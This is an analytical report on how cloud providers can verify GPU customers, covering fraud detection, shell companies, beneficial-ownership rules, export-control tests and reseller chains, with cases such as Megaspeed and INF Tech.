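Providers publish large totals for the fraud they block but few results that show how well their detection works. Microsoft's *Cyber Signals Issue 9* (2025) reports that between April 2024 and April 2025 the company stopped $4 billion in attempted fraud, rejected 49,000 fraudulent applications to its partner programmes and blocked about 1.6 million automated sign-ups an hour. The $4 billion includes scams aimed at Microsoft's customers, and the sign-ups were for all kinds of Microsoft services, so neither figure measures how many people tried to get cloud GPUs by fraud.

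The share that got through is also unclear, because even a large number of blocked attempts is little guide to the number missed. Microsoft received 15.9 billion requests to create accounts in the first half of 2025, and more than 90% came from malicious bots. That is about 3.3 million bot requests an hour, twice the number that the company says it blocked. This doesn't mean that half of the bots succeeded, because the periods differ and Microsoft may have counted the two things differently.

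Research on recognising workloads gives clearer results. Heim and colleagues describe classifiers that identified the type of AI model with 95% accuracy after being trained on measurements from more than 3,000 GPU jobs at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Other researchers got similar results for scientific computing using only power consumption. But the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, so real customers' jobs would probably be harder to classify. The classifiers also identified only the type of work, which doesn't show whether a customer is dishonest.

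Even a fraud detector that catches 95% of fraudsters and wrongly flags 5% of honest customers would not be accurate enough to suspend accounts automatically. If 100 of 10,000 new accounts were fraudulent, it would flag 95 fraudsters and 495 honest customers, so about five out of six suspensions would be mistakes.

A regulator who wants to judge how well a provider detects fraud should ask how many frauds the provider discovered only through a chargeback or an unpaid bill, how long those accounts had run, how much computing they had used, and how many suspensions the provider later reversed.

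### When to check identity again

A check at sign-up can't show whether the same person still controls the account six months later, or whether a small customer has become a very large one. Repeating it every month would annoy honest customers and mostly produce the same answers. It makes more sense to check again after particular events:

- a request for a much larger quota or for deferred billing
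- a failed charge or a chargeback
- a new card, email address or phone number shortly before a jump in spending
- a strong link to an account suspended for fraud
- a load that doesn't fit the stated business

The provider should cap the account's use at its current level until the customer passes the repeat check. Ho passed AWS's repeat checks by sending more documents, so a repeat check should use a different method from the original. The provider could phone a number it found independently, or ask for a live face check if the customer has only sent documents.

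A provider can run some checks without involving the customer. It can compare existing customers with the sanctions lists whenever the lists change, since a party that was lawful to serve in March may be on the SDN list by June. It can also rerun its fraud analysis on old accounts as it learns new patterns. Microsoft recommends closing accounts that this later analysis identifies as fraudulent.

### How a suspended customer can appeal

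A start-up suspended by mistake may wait weeks to get its machines back if GPUs are scarce and the provider has given them to another customer. When the danger is small, the provider can pause the work but keep the machines reserved while an employee reviews the case. Holding eight H100s for four hours costs the provider $96 in lost rent, at $3 per GPU per hour.

The notice should tell the customer whether the problem concerns payment, identity or use, and what evidence would help. It shouldn't list the exact signals, since fraudsters will read it too. An employee who didn't make the original decision should review the appeal, within a day if the customer's work has stopped. EU data protection law gives people a right to human review of some decisions that software makes alone, if those decisions affect them seriously enough.

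The customer may be able to explain the activity easily. A start-up, for example, might show that its contractor set up the other accounts on the same laptop, or that an intruder installed the miner. If the only remaining doubt is about payment, the provider can accept advance payment by bank transfer and let the customer continue. Prepayment doesn't resolve doubts about who the customer is.

Meanwhile, the provider should keep the customer's files for a published period, such as 30 days, because deleting a half-trained model could do more damage than the suspension. If the appeal fails, the provider can normally return any unused balance to the account the money came from. After a sanctions match, the law may require the provider to freeze the money instead.

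## Checking a company and the people who own it

A front company can apply for a GPU account without forging any documents. It may be a shell company with a real registration number, and its directors may be willing participants with genuine passports. Such a company would pass a check that tests only whether its documents are authentic.

Shell companies are also cheap and common. Findley, Nielson and Sharman say in *Global Shell Games* that one costs a few hundred to a few thousand dollars and takes a few hours or days to set up. They add that a large majority have lawful uses, such as holding a group's shares in other businesses, so a provider can't simply refuse every company without staff.

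The provider has to find out whether the company is registered, whether it does any business, who owns it, who controls it, and where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Checking the registration takes a few minutes, but an outsider may never be able to establish with certainty where the ultimate parent is headquartered.

### Is the company registered?

Most countries let anyone look up a company's number, status and date of formation. A provider should get these details directly from the official register, because an applicant can alter a certificate. It should also confirm that the applicant is authorised to act for the company, because a fraudster can copy a real company's details from a public register as easily as Ho used Merrill's. Calling a phone number that the provider has found independently is a good defence against both kinds of impersonation.

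A registration shows that somebody filed the forms and paid the fee. Many founders leave the filing to a formation agent, a business that registers companies for clients and may also supply an office address or stand-in directors. Under international rules against money laundering, authorities must be able to trace a company to its real owners. Findley and his co-authors argue that this tracing works only if the agents collect proof of identity, because few registers did so at the time.

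#### What formation agents asked for

To find out whether agents followed the rules, the three researchers posed as 21 invented consultants. They sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 agents in 182 countries, asking what a company would cost and which identity documents the agent would need. They counted a reply as fully compliant only if the agent wanted a certified or notarised copy of a government photo ID.

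Most of the emails got no answer. Among the agents who replied, 22% asked for no identity documents and about 26% asked for something weaker than the rules require. Roughly a quarter asked for proper identification, and the rest refused. A customer would have needed about 12 approaches, on average, to get an offer that required no documents.

The researchers also varied the customer's story at random. Some agents heard from a consultant in a country with little corruption, such as Sweden, and others from one who worked on government procurement in a country known for corruption. The second customer should have worried them more, but in the international sample the share of emails that produced an offer without documents was almost the same for both, at 8.7% and 8.9%. The share fell to 5.4% for a customer whose story suggested terrorist financing.

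Offering to pay extra for confidentiality had mixed effects. The share of emails that led to a request for certified documents fell from 18.9% to 14.2%, but the share that led to an offer that required no documents also fell, from 8.7% to 6.0%.

Agents in tax havens followed the rules more often than agents in rich countries. Of the American agents who replied, 41.5% asked for no documents, compared with 16.5% in the separate international sample. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues) also found that firms in rich countries were less compliant than those in developing ones. A provider therefore has no good reason to assume that somebody checked the owner of a Delaware company more carefully than the owner of a Cayman Islands one.

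These results measure what agents offered by email. Some agents might have asked for a passport before completing the sale, so the number of untraceable companies could be lower than the replies suggest.

The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that 10% of approaches produced an offer without documents, up from 8.7%, and that requests for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. Refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. The researchers had searched for agents more thoroughly the second time, and some firms had left the industry, so the two samples differ. The safest reading is that ten years of stricter rules produced no visible improvement.

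Stricter rules can still help. In the first round, formation agents were more compliant in countries with stronger laws, although the laws explained only about 17% of the variation in compliance. Several countries that regulate these agents had near-perfect compliance. A provider could reasonably give more weight to a registration from one of those countries.

#### Whether the company's bank knows more

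A business bank account is additional evidence, because banks must identify the owners of their corporate customers. In a follow-up study, *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) formed real shell companies and asked internationally connected banks around the world for accounts. Some companies looked harmless, while others showed signs of corruption, tax evasion or terrorist financing.

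Findley, Gullo and colleagues report that the banks, like the formation agents, treated risky customers much the same as other customers. A bank could do this and still check every applicant strictly, but a cloud provider shouldn't assume that a bank looked harder at a suspicious company before opening its account.

### Does it do any business?

A real business usually leaves evidence that is harder to fake than a registration. This may include employees with work histories, customers who will confirm their purchases, tax filings, and an office where the receptionist recognises the company's name. A provider can check the address online in minutes and send somebody to visit before signing a large contract.

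Chip sales provide some of the clearest recent examples of what such research can find. The US Commerce Department cleared a Beijing company called New Matrix to assemble Nvidia's H200 chips into AI computers. *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), a New York Times investigation reprinted in The Business Times, found that the company's listed address was an unfinished shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. The building's directory did not list New Matrix, and the industrial park's management staff had no record of it.

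A second approved company, Maginfra, also had an empty office, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai fantomcégek jutottak Nvidia AI-chipekhez* (2026). Maginfra shared patents and staff with Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the US government blacklisted in 2023 for supporting China's military. New Matrix and Maginfra sought to buy chips and did not rent cloud accounts, but a cloud provider could do the same research on a company that wants to rent.

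An empty office doesn't prove that a company is a front. New Matrix was only 17 months old, and an honest start-up might register an address before moving in or let its employees work from home. The reporters strengthened the evidence against New Matrix by also checking its owners. Chinese corporate records tied the owners to a private equity fund that the United States blacklisted in 2024, and two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with the fund.

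Both companies had already passed a government review for national security risks. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reports that Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, doubted that either the Commerce Department or Nvidia was doing enough due diligence. A provider would be unwise to assume that somebody else has investigated a customer because it has an export licence.

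These checks are harder for young companies to pass, because they have few customers and no published accounts. A start-up can offer other evidence, such as a letter from an investor whom the provider can contact independently, or a video call in which the founders explain what they are building. A provider would probably have exposed Parks's invented training business by asking to speak to one of the schools or employers sending it students.

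### Who owns it?

Ownership often runs through several companies. Suppose a listed firm holds 60% of company A, A holds 60% of company B, and B applies for GPUs. Unrelated investors hold the remaining shares, and every share carries one vote.

The listed firm owns 60% of A, and A owns 60% of B, so the firm's share of B is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. If both companies paid out all their profits, the firm would receive 36 cents of each dollar that B earned. But the firm can outvote all the other shareholders at A, and through A all the others at B, so it can choose B's directors even though multiplying the stakes makes it look like a minority investor.

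#### The Treasury's 50% rule

The Treasury's OFAC applies its 50% threshold at each step of the chain instead of multiplying the percentages. If the firm in the example is on the SDN list, its 60% stake in A means that A is blocked too. OFAC then counts all of A's 60% stake in B, so B is also blocked.

In OFAC's example, a blocked person owns half of one company, which owns half of another. The second company is blocked, although multiplying the two stakes gives the person only a 25% share of it.

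A company with a larger multiplied share may not be blocked. If the listed firm holds 49% of A, and A holds all of B, the firm's multiplied share of B is 49%, but the rule blocks neither A nor B. A provider that screens customers by multiplying percentages would worry more about B than about the company it must refuse.

#### The affiliates rule

In September 2025 BIS adopted nearly the same method for the Entity List. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) gives an example in which two listed firms own 35% and 15% of company C. Their combined stake is 50%, so the restrictions extend to C. If C owns half of company D, the restrictions extend to D as well.

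BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension of this rule until 10 January 2027. Until then, a legally separate subsidiary doesn't fall under Entity List restrictions merely because its parent is listed.

The rule would matter most to a provider that ships servers abroad, because BIS has not treated renting access to servers as an export. It would apply only to foreign companies, so it would not cover a listed firm's Californian subsidiary.

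Exporters covered by the rule could be liable even if they didn't know who owned the customer. If an exporter knew that a listed firm owned part of the customer but not how much, it would have to determine the share, get a licence or find an exception before shipping. BIS acknowledged that its screening list would no longer name every restricted company, since it would not include all of the listed firms' subsidiaries.

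#### The ultimate-parent test

Coverage under the remote-access rule of November 2026 depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, not on whether either is on a list. If the firm at the top of the example is an unlisted company with its headquarters in Beijing, B is a covered customer, although neither 50% rule applies to it. If the firm is on the SDN list and has its headquarters in Dubai, OFAC blocks B, but the remote-access rule doesn't cover it.

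The table compares the tests when B is a foreign company. In each row, unrelated investors hold the other shares.

| Ownership of B | Share multiplied through | OFAC's rule, if the top firm is on the SDN list | Affiliates rule, if it takes effect and the top firm is on the Entity List | Ultimate-parent test, if the top firm is in Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top firm holds 60% of A; A holds 60% of B | 36% | Blocked | Restricted | Covered |
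| Top firm holds 49% of A; A holds 100% of B | 49% | Not blocked | Not automatically restricted, but a red flag | Depends on who controls A |
| Top firm holds 60% of A and 10% of B; A holds 40% of B | 34% | Blocked, because 40% and 10% make 50% | Restricted | Probably covered |

A provider needs to record the percentage at each step of the chain, because it can't apply any of the tests with a single figure for the whole chain.

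### Who controls it?

A company can control another while owning little or none of it. Suppose an investor holds 10% of an applicant but appoints three of its five directors and lends it the money to rent GPUs. Neither 50% rule would count that as ownership. Mondaq's *BIS expands end user controls through adoption of 50 percent rule* explains that both rules concern ownership, not control, and that restrictions extend from a listed party to the companies it owns, but not to its own shareholders.

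A listed company's sister company can therefore be free of automatic restrictions, even if the two share an office and a chief executive. BIS would treat significant minority ownership, overlapping boards and other signs of control as red flags that call for more investigation. New Matrix's and Maginfra's reported connections to blacklisted firms are red flags of this kind. A company's "ties" to a listed fund may be a good reason to ask questions, but they don't show that the fund owns 50% of the company.

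A nominee director or shareholder appears in a company's records but acts on somebody else's instructions, which makes it harder to see who controls the company. Formation agents sell this service, and customers often buy it for lawful reasons, such as meeting a requirement for a local director.

Contracts can also give control of a company. Some Chinese technology groups use them to control operating companies in China whose shares belong to individual Chinese citizens, partly because Chinese law limits foreign ownership in their industry. Someone who traced only the shares would find those individuals and miss the group.

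A provider can look at who behaves like the owner, even though it can't observe a private agreement. For example, the person who negotiates the contract may work for another company, or the payments may come from a firm that isn't on the ownership chart. Two supposedly independent customers may share staff, patents or a web domain. For a large contract, the provider can ask for the shareholders' agreement and for details of any loan that pays for the GPUs.

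None of these signs is conclusive. Start-ups often borrow money, share offices and give investors seats on the board. If a venture capital fund with a 20% stake appoints one of five directors, it has influence but not control. The provider should ask what the investor can decide alone and what it can veto.

### Where is the ultimate parent?

The company at the top of an ownership chain may be registered in one country and run from another. Alibaba's parent company, for example, is registered in the Cayman Islands but has its headquarters in Hangzhou. A provider that recorded only the country of registration would classify an Alibaba subsidiary as part of a Cayman group. Providers should also ask where the senior managers work and where the board makes its decisions.

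Private equity funds are harder to assess because one fund may have a manager in Hong Kong, investors in Canada and a registration in Luxembourg. The manager usually decides how to use the fund's votes, so the manager's location is probably more informative than the investors' nationalities. A provider with such a customer should get legal advice before relying on that view to exceed the remote-access limit.

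A company's local address can distract from its foreign parent. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) found that both companies had Chinese owners. *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* (Haslam, 2026) reports that one was among Nvidia's "preferred partners" and that the other had changed its name after the United States blacklisted its Chinese parent. Like New Matrix and Maginfra, they dealt in chips and did not rent cloud accounts.

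Chinese ownership doesn't show that either company broke the law or sent chips to China. But if the renamed company applied for a GPU account, a search for only its current name might miss the connection to its parent. Company registers usually keep former names, so a provider should search those too, and look at any change of name or owner that closely follows a new listing.

### What ownership registers can tell a provider

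Many governments now collect the names of beneficial owners, but a cloud provider often can't see them.

| Place | Who can see the register of beneficial owners | What a provider can usually look up |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Government agencies and, with the customer's consent, banks | State company records, which often omit the owners |
| United Kingdom | Anyone | People with more than 25% of the shares or votes, or other significant control |
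| European Union | Authorities, banks and people with a "legitimate interest" | Depends on the country and whether the provider qualifies |
| Singapore | Public agencies | Directors and direct shareholders |
| Hong Kong | Law enforcement officers | Directors and direct shareholders |

The American register now covers very few companies. In 2023 Egan and Heim expected new reporting duties to reduce the risk that shell companies would hide the owners of AI computing. The duties began in January 2024, but in March 2025 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) exempted all companies formed in the United States. Foreign companies that register to do business in an American state must still report, though they need not name American owners. The exemption still appears to be in place, so a new company like Parks's MultiMillionaire LLC would not have to tell FinCEN who owned it.

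American banks must still identify anyone who owns at least 25% of a corporate customer, as well as one person who manages or controls it. The second requirement matters because five owners with 20% each would all fall below the 25% threshold.

On 17 November 2026 FinCEN proposed changes to these bank rules. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) explains that the proposal would make permanent an existing exemption from collecting the same information each time a customer opens another account. It would also stop banks from accepting an individual taxpayer identification number in place of an owner's Social Security number, and confirm that banks may ask about immigration status and permission to work when other risks justify it. Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

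WilmerHale welcomes the first change because asking again creates a lot of friction for little benefit. That is reasonable for a bank that keeps monitoring the customer, but a cloud provider that relies on the bank's original check may miss a later sale of the company. The proposal neither requires cloud providers to check anything nor gives them access to what banks collect.

The British register is the most useful of the five because it is free and public. It used to accept almost anything. Findley, Gullo and colleagues mention an owner called "Mr Jesus Christ" whose country of residence was "Heaven". In November 2025 the United Kingdom began requiring directors and people with significant control to verify their identities, with a transition period for existing companies. The requirement should remove most invented people, but a real person with a verified identity can still falsely claim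 to be the owner.

The EU's highest court ruled in November 2022 that giving the general public access to ownership registers violated the owners' privacy. A 2024 directive allows access for people with a legitimate interest, including some businesses that want to avoid a transaction linked to money laundering. A cloud provider might qualify on that ground, but the ground would fit a concern about sanctions better than a concern about where a customer's parent company has its headquarters.

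There are good arguments for limiting access. A public register can expose a wealthy owner to kidnapping or help a stalker find a victim. Privacy laws also protect people who have done nothing to attract suspicion. But limited access makes the provider depend more on what the customer chooses to disclose.

In Singapore and Hong Kong, a provider can still trace part of the ownership chain through public lists of shareholders. If a Singapore company's only shareholder is a British company, the provider can continue in the British register. It usually can't go further once it reaches a company in a place that doesn't publish shareholders, such as the British Virgin Islands. China's records can be more helpful, as they were to the reporters who investigated New Matrix, but the provider may need somebody who reads Chinese.

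### What to ask the customer for

Since no register is complete, the provider should ask the company for an ownership chart that continues up to real people, a listed public company or a government. The chart should give the percentage owned at each step and explain any control that doesn't come from shares. The provider can then compare the chart with public records and investigate any differences. Leaving out a majority owner is harder to explain as a mistake than leaving out a small investor.

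A dishonest customer may still sign a false chart, but the provider then has a clear reason to end the contract. The contract should require the customer to report a change of owner, because a company that was independent when it signed may have a parent company six months later.

Asking every small customer for a full ownership chart and supporting documents would be excessive. A two-person start-up that rents one GPU can name its owners and the country of any parent company on the sign-up form, and the provider can check a sample of these answers. The provider should ask for the full chart and documents before it grants a large quota or signs a long contract. It can also pay a specialist firm to trace ownership, though such firms work partly from the same incomplete registers.

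Sometimes the provider finds nothing suspicious but still can't identify the ultimate parent. For the remote-access rule, it could count that customer as covered. A company renting 64 H100s would then use about 1 million of the 12 million TPP allowed, so the provider could serve a few such customers without getting close to the limit. This doesn't work for sanctions, because a provider may not rent any amount of computing to a blocked company.

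## Finding the real user behind a reseller or intermediary

Tracing a company's owners doesn't show who will use the GPUs it rents. A reseller in Singapore may belong entirely to Singaporeans and still sell most of its capacity to a company in Beijing. Because the Beijing company owns no part of the reseller, it won't appear even on an accurate ownership chart.

Reporters have documented several cases of Chinese companies and universities, some of them on the Entity List, getting computing power through intermediaries. But in most of the rentals nobody seems to have lied to the provider, because until November 2026 they usually didn't need to.

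### The cases from 2023 to 2025

In 2023 the Financial Times reported that iFlytek, a state-backed Chinese voice recognition company, was renting Nvidia's A100 GPUs to develop AI products. The United States had put iFlytek on the Entity List over allegations that it helped the Chinese government suppress the Uyghurs. Techzine's *Chinese AI companies avoid US sanctions by using cloud services*, which summarises the newspaper's findings, attributes the story to unnamed sources and does not give the number of GPUs or the provider's name. The rental was probably lawful, since BIS had long held that selling computing time is not an export.

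A customer in China could even rent such GPUs from a Chinese company. Techzine gives the example of AI-Galaxy, a Shanghai cloud company founded by former employees of Nvidia and Alibaba's cloud business. It charged $10 an hour for eight A100s, or $1.25 per GPU.

According to the same reporting, SenseTime, a facial recognition company added to the Entity List at the same time as iFlytek, used intermediaries to buy banned American components. Because SenseTime was buying hardware, BIS's position on cloud computing did not help it, and anyone who knowingly supplied it with controlled parts would have needed a licence.

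Other Chinese companies could rent directly from the largest American cloud providers. Osawa and Holmes reported in The Information that Google and Microsoft were offering Chinese companies, including AI start-ups, access to Nvidia GPUs in data centres outside China. Many smaller providers in the United States, Europe and Asia did the same.

Some Chinese buyers identified themselves in public tenders, which invite companies to bid for a contract. In August 2024 Reuters reviewed such tenders and found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking restricted American technology or cloud services. According to SiliconANGLE's *Chinese organizations use public cloud to access restricted AI chips* (2024), many planned to use intermediaries. Reuters reported that Shenzhen University spent about $28,000 on AWS machines with A100s and H100s through a company called Yunda Technology. A research institute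 planned to spend a similar sum on AWS for its own language model. Another university bought access to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, enough to process 40 billion tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes.

These were small purchases. Even at $3 per GPU-hour, less than AWS charged at the time, $28,000 would rent an eight-H100 server for only about seven weeks. AWS told Reuters that it complied with American trade laws, and SiliconANGLE notes that those laws did not prohibit renting the chips through the cloud.

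In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported a much larger deal, in which INF Tech, an AI start-up in Shanghai, would use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs in Indonesia. Nvidia had sold the chips to Aivres, a Californian server maker partly owned by the blacklisted Chinese company Inspur. Aivres sold servers containing them to Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, for about $100 million. Indosat then knowingly rented the servers to INF Tech.

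Lawyers told the newspaper that this kind of arrangement was generally legal. The remote-access rule of November 2026 would now require a licence for it, because 2,300 Blackwell GPUs have about seven times the computing power the rule allows without one.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, worked on a far larger scale. TechSpot reports that Megaspeed built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing capacity to Chinese technology giants. As the provider, Megaspeed presumably knew who its customers were, and the companies least likely to know were further up the supply chain.

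C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, estimates that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. If each GPU cost about $40,000 including its share of the server, that would be roughly 115,000 GPUs. C4ADS also found a network of beneficial owners who may have ties to China. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent is Chinese, exporters needed a licence to send it advanced chips.

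Investigators suspect that Megaspeed may have sent GPUs to China, which export controls prohibited. That would be more serious than renting GPUs to Chinese customers, and evidence that Megaspeed had such customers does not show that it smuggled anything.

The American investigation of Megaspeed began in 2024. Singapore opened its own in February 2025 over possible false declarations connected to server purchases, according to Greenwood and Cameron's *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*. In May 2025, American investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month, they inspected the company in person with Singaporean law enforcement officials, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

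Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June or July 2025 (reports differ). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, explained the decision to a Senate committee on 3 December 2026. *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Megaspeed had been "unwilling" to let Nvidia's compliance staff inspect certain boxes during a site visit.

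Five weeks earlier, Huang had been more reassuring. *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026) quotes him as saying that Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's GPUs and "counted every one". Nvidia may have counted them at another time or seen inside the boxes later. But Huang has since acknowledged a relationship with Megaspeed's former chief executive, so his assurance is not independent evidence. Even a perfect count would show only where the GPUs were, not who was using them over the internet.

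*Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's finding that hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of hardware arrived after Nvidia said it had cut Megaspeed off. This may be because Nvidia usually sells chips to server makers, which sell finished machines to companies like Megaspeed. A ban works only if every server maker follows it, and some may have been filling older orders.

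The government's response was slow and remains disputed. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) is based on a New York Times report that relied largely on unnamed officials. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book". The Justice Department has since taken over the case as a criminal investigation.

On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List, along with six companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand that it considers affiliates. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *US blacklists Megaspeed* that listed companies struggle to get spare parts and updates for equipment they already run, so the listing could also affect Megaspeed's customers.

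As of 1 December there were no public charges or court filings, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Megaspeed denies the reports, calling them "not supported by verifiable evidence". It has hired outside lawyers to run an internal investigation, according to CNBC reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left in 2025, Opens Probe* (2026). The chair of the Senate Banking Committee has demanded all of Nvidia's records on Megaspeed.

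### Purchases that involved no cloud account

The rest of the C4ADS report covers purchases and shipments of chips. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, as part of much larger contracts that went through companies that lacked the proper credentials. C4ADS also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

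Together, these purchases and shipments come to about a third of 1% of the value of Megaspeed's imports. C4ADS could count only chips named in the documents it found and considers its totals almost certainly too low, so the small share doesn't show that smuggling was rare. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At 1.5 kilowatts per GPU, including cooling and other equipment, that would be about a million GPUs.

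A cloud provider's sign-up checks can't affect GPU smuggling, because the buyers never apply for an account. If smuggling is as large as SemiAnalysis believes, a Chinese company that can't rent GPUs abroad has another way to get them.

### Did anyone hide the user from the provider?

The table compares the main cases. The last column describes the law at the time and not the rule of November 2026.

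| Case | Scale | Who held the contract | Who used the hardware | Reported lie to the supplier | Lawful at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iFlytek's rental, 2023 | Unknown | Unknown | iFlytek | None | Probably |
| SenseTime's purchases, 2023 | Unknown | Intermediaries | SenseTime | Unclear | Probably not, without a licence |
| Shenzhen University, 2024 | $28,000 | Yunda Technology, apparently | The university | None | Probably |
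| INF Tech, 2025 | About 2,300 GPUs | INF Tech | INF Tech | None | Probably |
| Megaspeed's rentals | $4.6 billion of hardware imported | Chinese technology companies | The same companies, presumably | None to Megaspeed | Disputed |
| Universities in the C4ADS report, 2025–26 | 56 chips | Uncredentialed companies | The universities | Unclear | Probably not, without a licence |

The evidence supports only "probably," because BIS's claims about whether earlier deployments were legal are contestable, as Morrison Foerster noted. A rental could also have broken a different restriction, such as the one on support for military intelligence.

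Better identity checks alone would not have stopped the rentals. If Indosat had asked INF Tech for its registration, its directors' passports and a full ownership chart, INF Tech could have answered truthfully. Indosat would have confirmed what it already knew, that its customer was a Chinese AI company, and the law would still have let Indosat sign the contract.

The Shenzhen University purchase is a partial exception. If Yunda opened the account in its own name, AWS may not have known about the university. Checking Yunda's documents more carefully would not have helped, but asking Yunda who would use the GPUs might have. The university was not really hiding, since its tender was public. Even if AWS had learned that the university was the user, it could still have accepted the order.

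A more deliberate case might be that of Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3. Stanciuc reports that a White House official accused it of illegally obtaining advanced Nvidia hardware and accessing it remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. If that party hid Moonshot's involvement from a data centre, this would be the kind of deception that checks on end users should catch. But the accusation leaves out which data centre was involved and what its operator knew.

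The clearest example of concealment comes from a Microsoft case that did not involve GPUs. In the 2023 settlement over sales that mostly went through resellers, the Treasury's OFAC found that some employees of Microsoft's Russian subsidiary had used a pseudonym to arrange orders for a blocked customer that Microsoft's own screening had already rejected. Sanctions prohibited the sale outright, which gave people a reason to hide the user.

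Open deals are also easier for reporters to find. A front company that hides its user publishes no tender, so the documented cases probably understate how often users were hidden.

### How a reseller breaks the chain of knowledge

Suppose a provider in Japan rents 1,000 H100s to a reseller in Singapore. The reseller divides them among 20 customers, and one of those customers rents its share to five more companies. The provider has verified only the reseller, but 24 other companies are using its GPUs. It has no contract with any of them and may not know their names.

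How much the provider can see depends on how the reseller works. Some resellers only handle billing and support, and each end user has its own account with the provider, so the provider can run the same checks it runs on direct customers. Other resellers rent everything through their own account and give their customers separate logins, so the provider sees all of those customers as one busy customer that pays on time.

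A reseller can also sell a finished service. The university that bought 40 billion tokens of OpenAI's models never needed to log in to a GPU. If a reseller trains or runs models for its clients, its own staff and software generate all the activity on the machines, so even a complete record of logins won't reveal the clients. The November rule still counts this as indirect access.

Errors accumulate along the chain. If each of three companies correctly identifies its own customer 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three identifications are correct only about 73% of the time. The figure is probably lower for evaders, because they can look for the reseller that asks the fewest questions.

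Honest resellers also have a reason to withhold their customers' names. A reseller profits by charging customers more than it pays the provider, and a provider that knows who the customers are could offer them a better deal directly. A refusal to name customers is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty, though the provider still needs to know who they are.

### What a provider can require of a reseller

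A provider's best opportunity to get this information is before it signs the contract, while it can still refuse the business.

#### Naming the end users

The contract can require the reseller to identify each end user before granting access. The provider needs the user's legal name, headquarters location, ultimate parent, and the maximum number of GPUs it may use at one time. BIS already requires a similar list from exporters seeking certain chip licences.

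Small users still count towards the remote-access limit, so the provider can't ignore them altogether. But it could ask the reseller for full details only on users with more than, say, eight GPUs, and for totals by country of headquarters for the rest. The reseller would still have to screen every user for sanctions.

A dishonest reseller can put a front company on the list. Even then, the provider has a name to investigate and can ask, for example, why a furniture importer in Kuala Lumpur needs 1,000 H100s. The reseller has also made a false statement, which gives the provider grounds to end the contract.

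#### Passing the checks down

The provider can require the reseller to check its customers to the provider's own standard and to put the same requirement in its contracts with other resellers. The customer identification rule the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have given providers similar responsibility for foreign resellers.

This saves the provider work, but it leaves the checking to a company that loses a sale whenever a customer fails a check. A simpler protection is to ban further reselling without the provider's written consent. The 20 customers in the example would then have to use the GPUs themselves, and only the reseller would stand between the provider and each user.

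#### The right to audit

The Megaspeed boxes illustrate why a supplier needs the right to inspect and a planned response to a refusal. If the reseller blocks an audit, the contract should let the provider suspend service after a short period to resolve any misunderstanding. Otherwise the reseller can keep using the GPUs while the two companies argue.

An audit of a reseller should focus on records, since the GPUs are usually in the provider's own building. The auditor could choose ten end users from the reseller's customer list, call them on phone numbers found independently, and compare the reseller's invoices with its bank receipts. If a customer is supposedly paying for 200 GPUs but has never sent any money, the reseller should explain why.

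The auditor can also compare the list with the provider's bill. A thousand GPUs running for a 30-day month use 720,000 GPU-hours. If the reseller's invoices to its customers add up to 560,000 GPU-hours, the other 160,000, equal to about 222 GPUs running all month, were not invoiced to any customer. Some of those GPUs may have been idle, which the provider can check from its own load measurements.

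#### Regular reports on remote users

A reseller's list of end users may be out of date within two months, so the reseller should update it monthly and report any large new user at once. The provider can make these reports harder to falsify by giving each end user a separate sub-account. If the reseller lists 20 users of similar size but one sub-account accounts for 90% of the computing, the provider should ask the reseller to explain the difference.

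Resellers that fear losing business could send their customers' names to an independent auditor. The auditor would screen them and give the provider only the totals by country and any sanctions-list matches. This seems fair for small users, but a provider should insist on knowing who the largest users are itself, because a mistake about them could put the provider over the limit.

### What chip sellers began to demand in November 2026

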